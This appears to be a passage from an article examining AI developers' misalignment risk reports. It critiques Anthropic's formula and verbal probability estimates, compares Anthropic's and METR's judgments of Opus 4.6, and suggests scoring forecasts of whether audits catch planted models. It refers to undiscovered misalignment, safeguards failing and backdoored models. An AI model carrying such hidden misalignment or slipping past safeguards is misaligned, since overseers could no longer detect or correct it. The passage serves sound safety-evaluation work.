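The August report comes close to a formula. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but likely to appear across many situations if it exists, and unknown and limited to particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic describes these terms with words such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

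Nobody can multiply verbal estimates of probability, and people interpret them differently. US intelligence agencies have a published scale on which "very unlikely" means a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Anthropic uses the same phrase for the chance that its models have a severe, widespread misalignment that it has not discovered. Anthropic may mean far less than 5 per cent, but readers can't tell. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as a matter of accounting but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the result.

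Agreement between experts is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic and METR both called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", but one could have meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. Neither Anthropic's April verdict nor METR's summaries of its two 2026 reviews attach a probability to the phrase. Mowshowitz agrees with "low" for August but rejects some of the claims behind it, including that the eight routes adequately represent what could go wrong.

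Asking experts for percentages would reveal such differences but would not make the percentages accurate. METR warns that in its earlier research it had difficulty getting well-calibrated answers from surveys like Anthropic's. The developers of EPSS, a system that forecasts attacks on software flaws, could check their forecasts against thousands of attacks in a month, but nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe that way.

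Experts could instead forecast smaller events that happen often, such as whether an audit will catch the next planted model. The Brier score, on which lower is better, would then measure their accuracy. If the audit failed, an expert who had been 95 per cent sure it would succeed would score 0.90, and one who had been 60 per cent sure would score 0.36. A single audit can't show which of them is the better judge, but a few dozen might.
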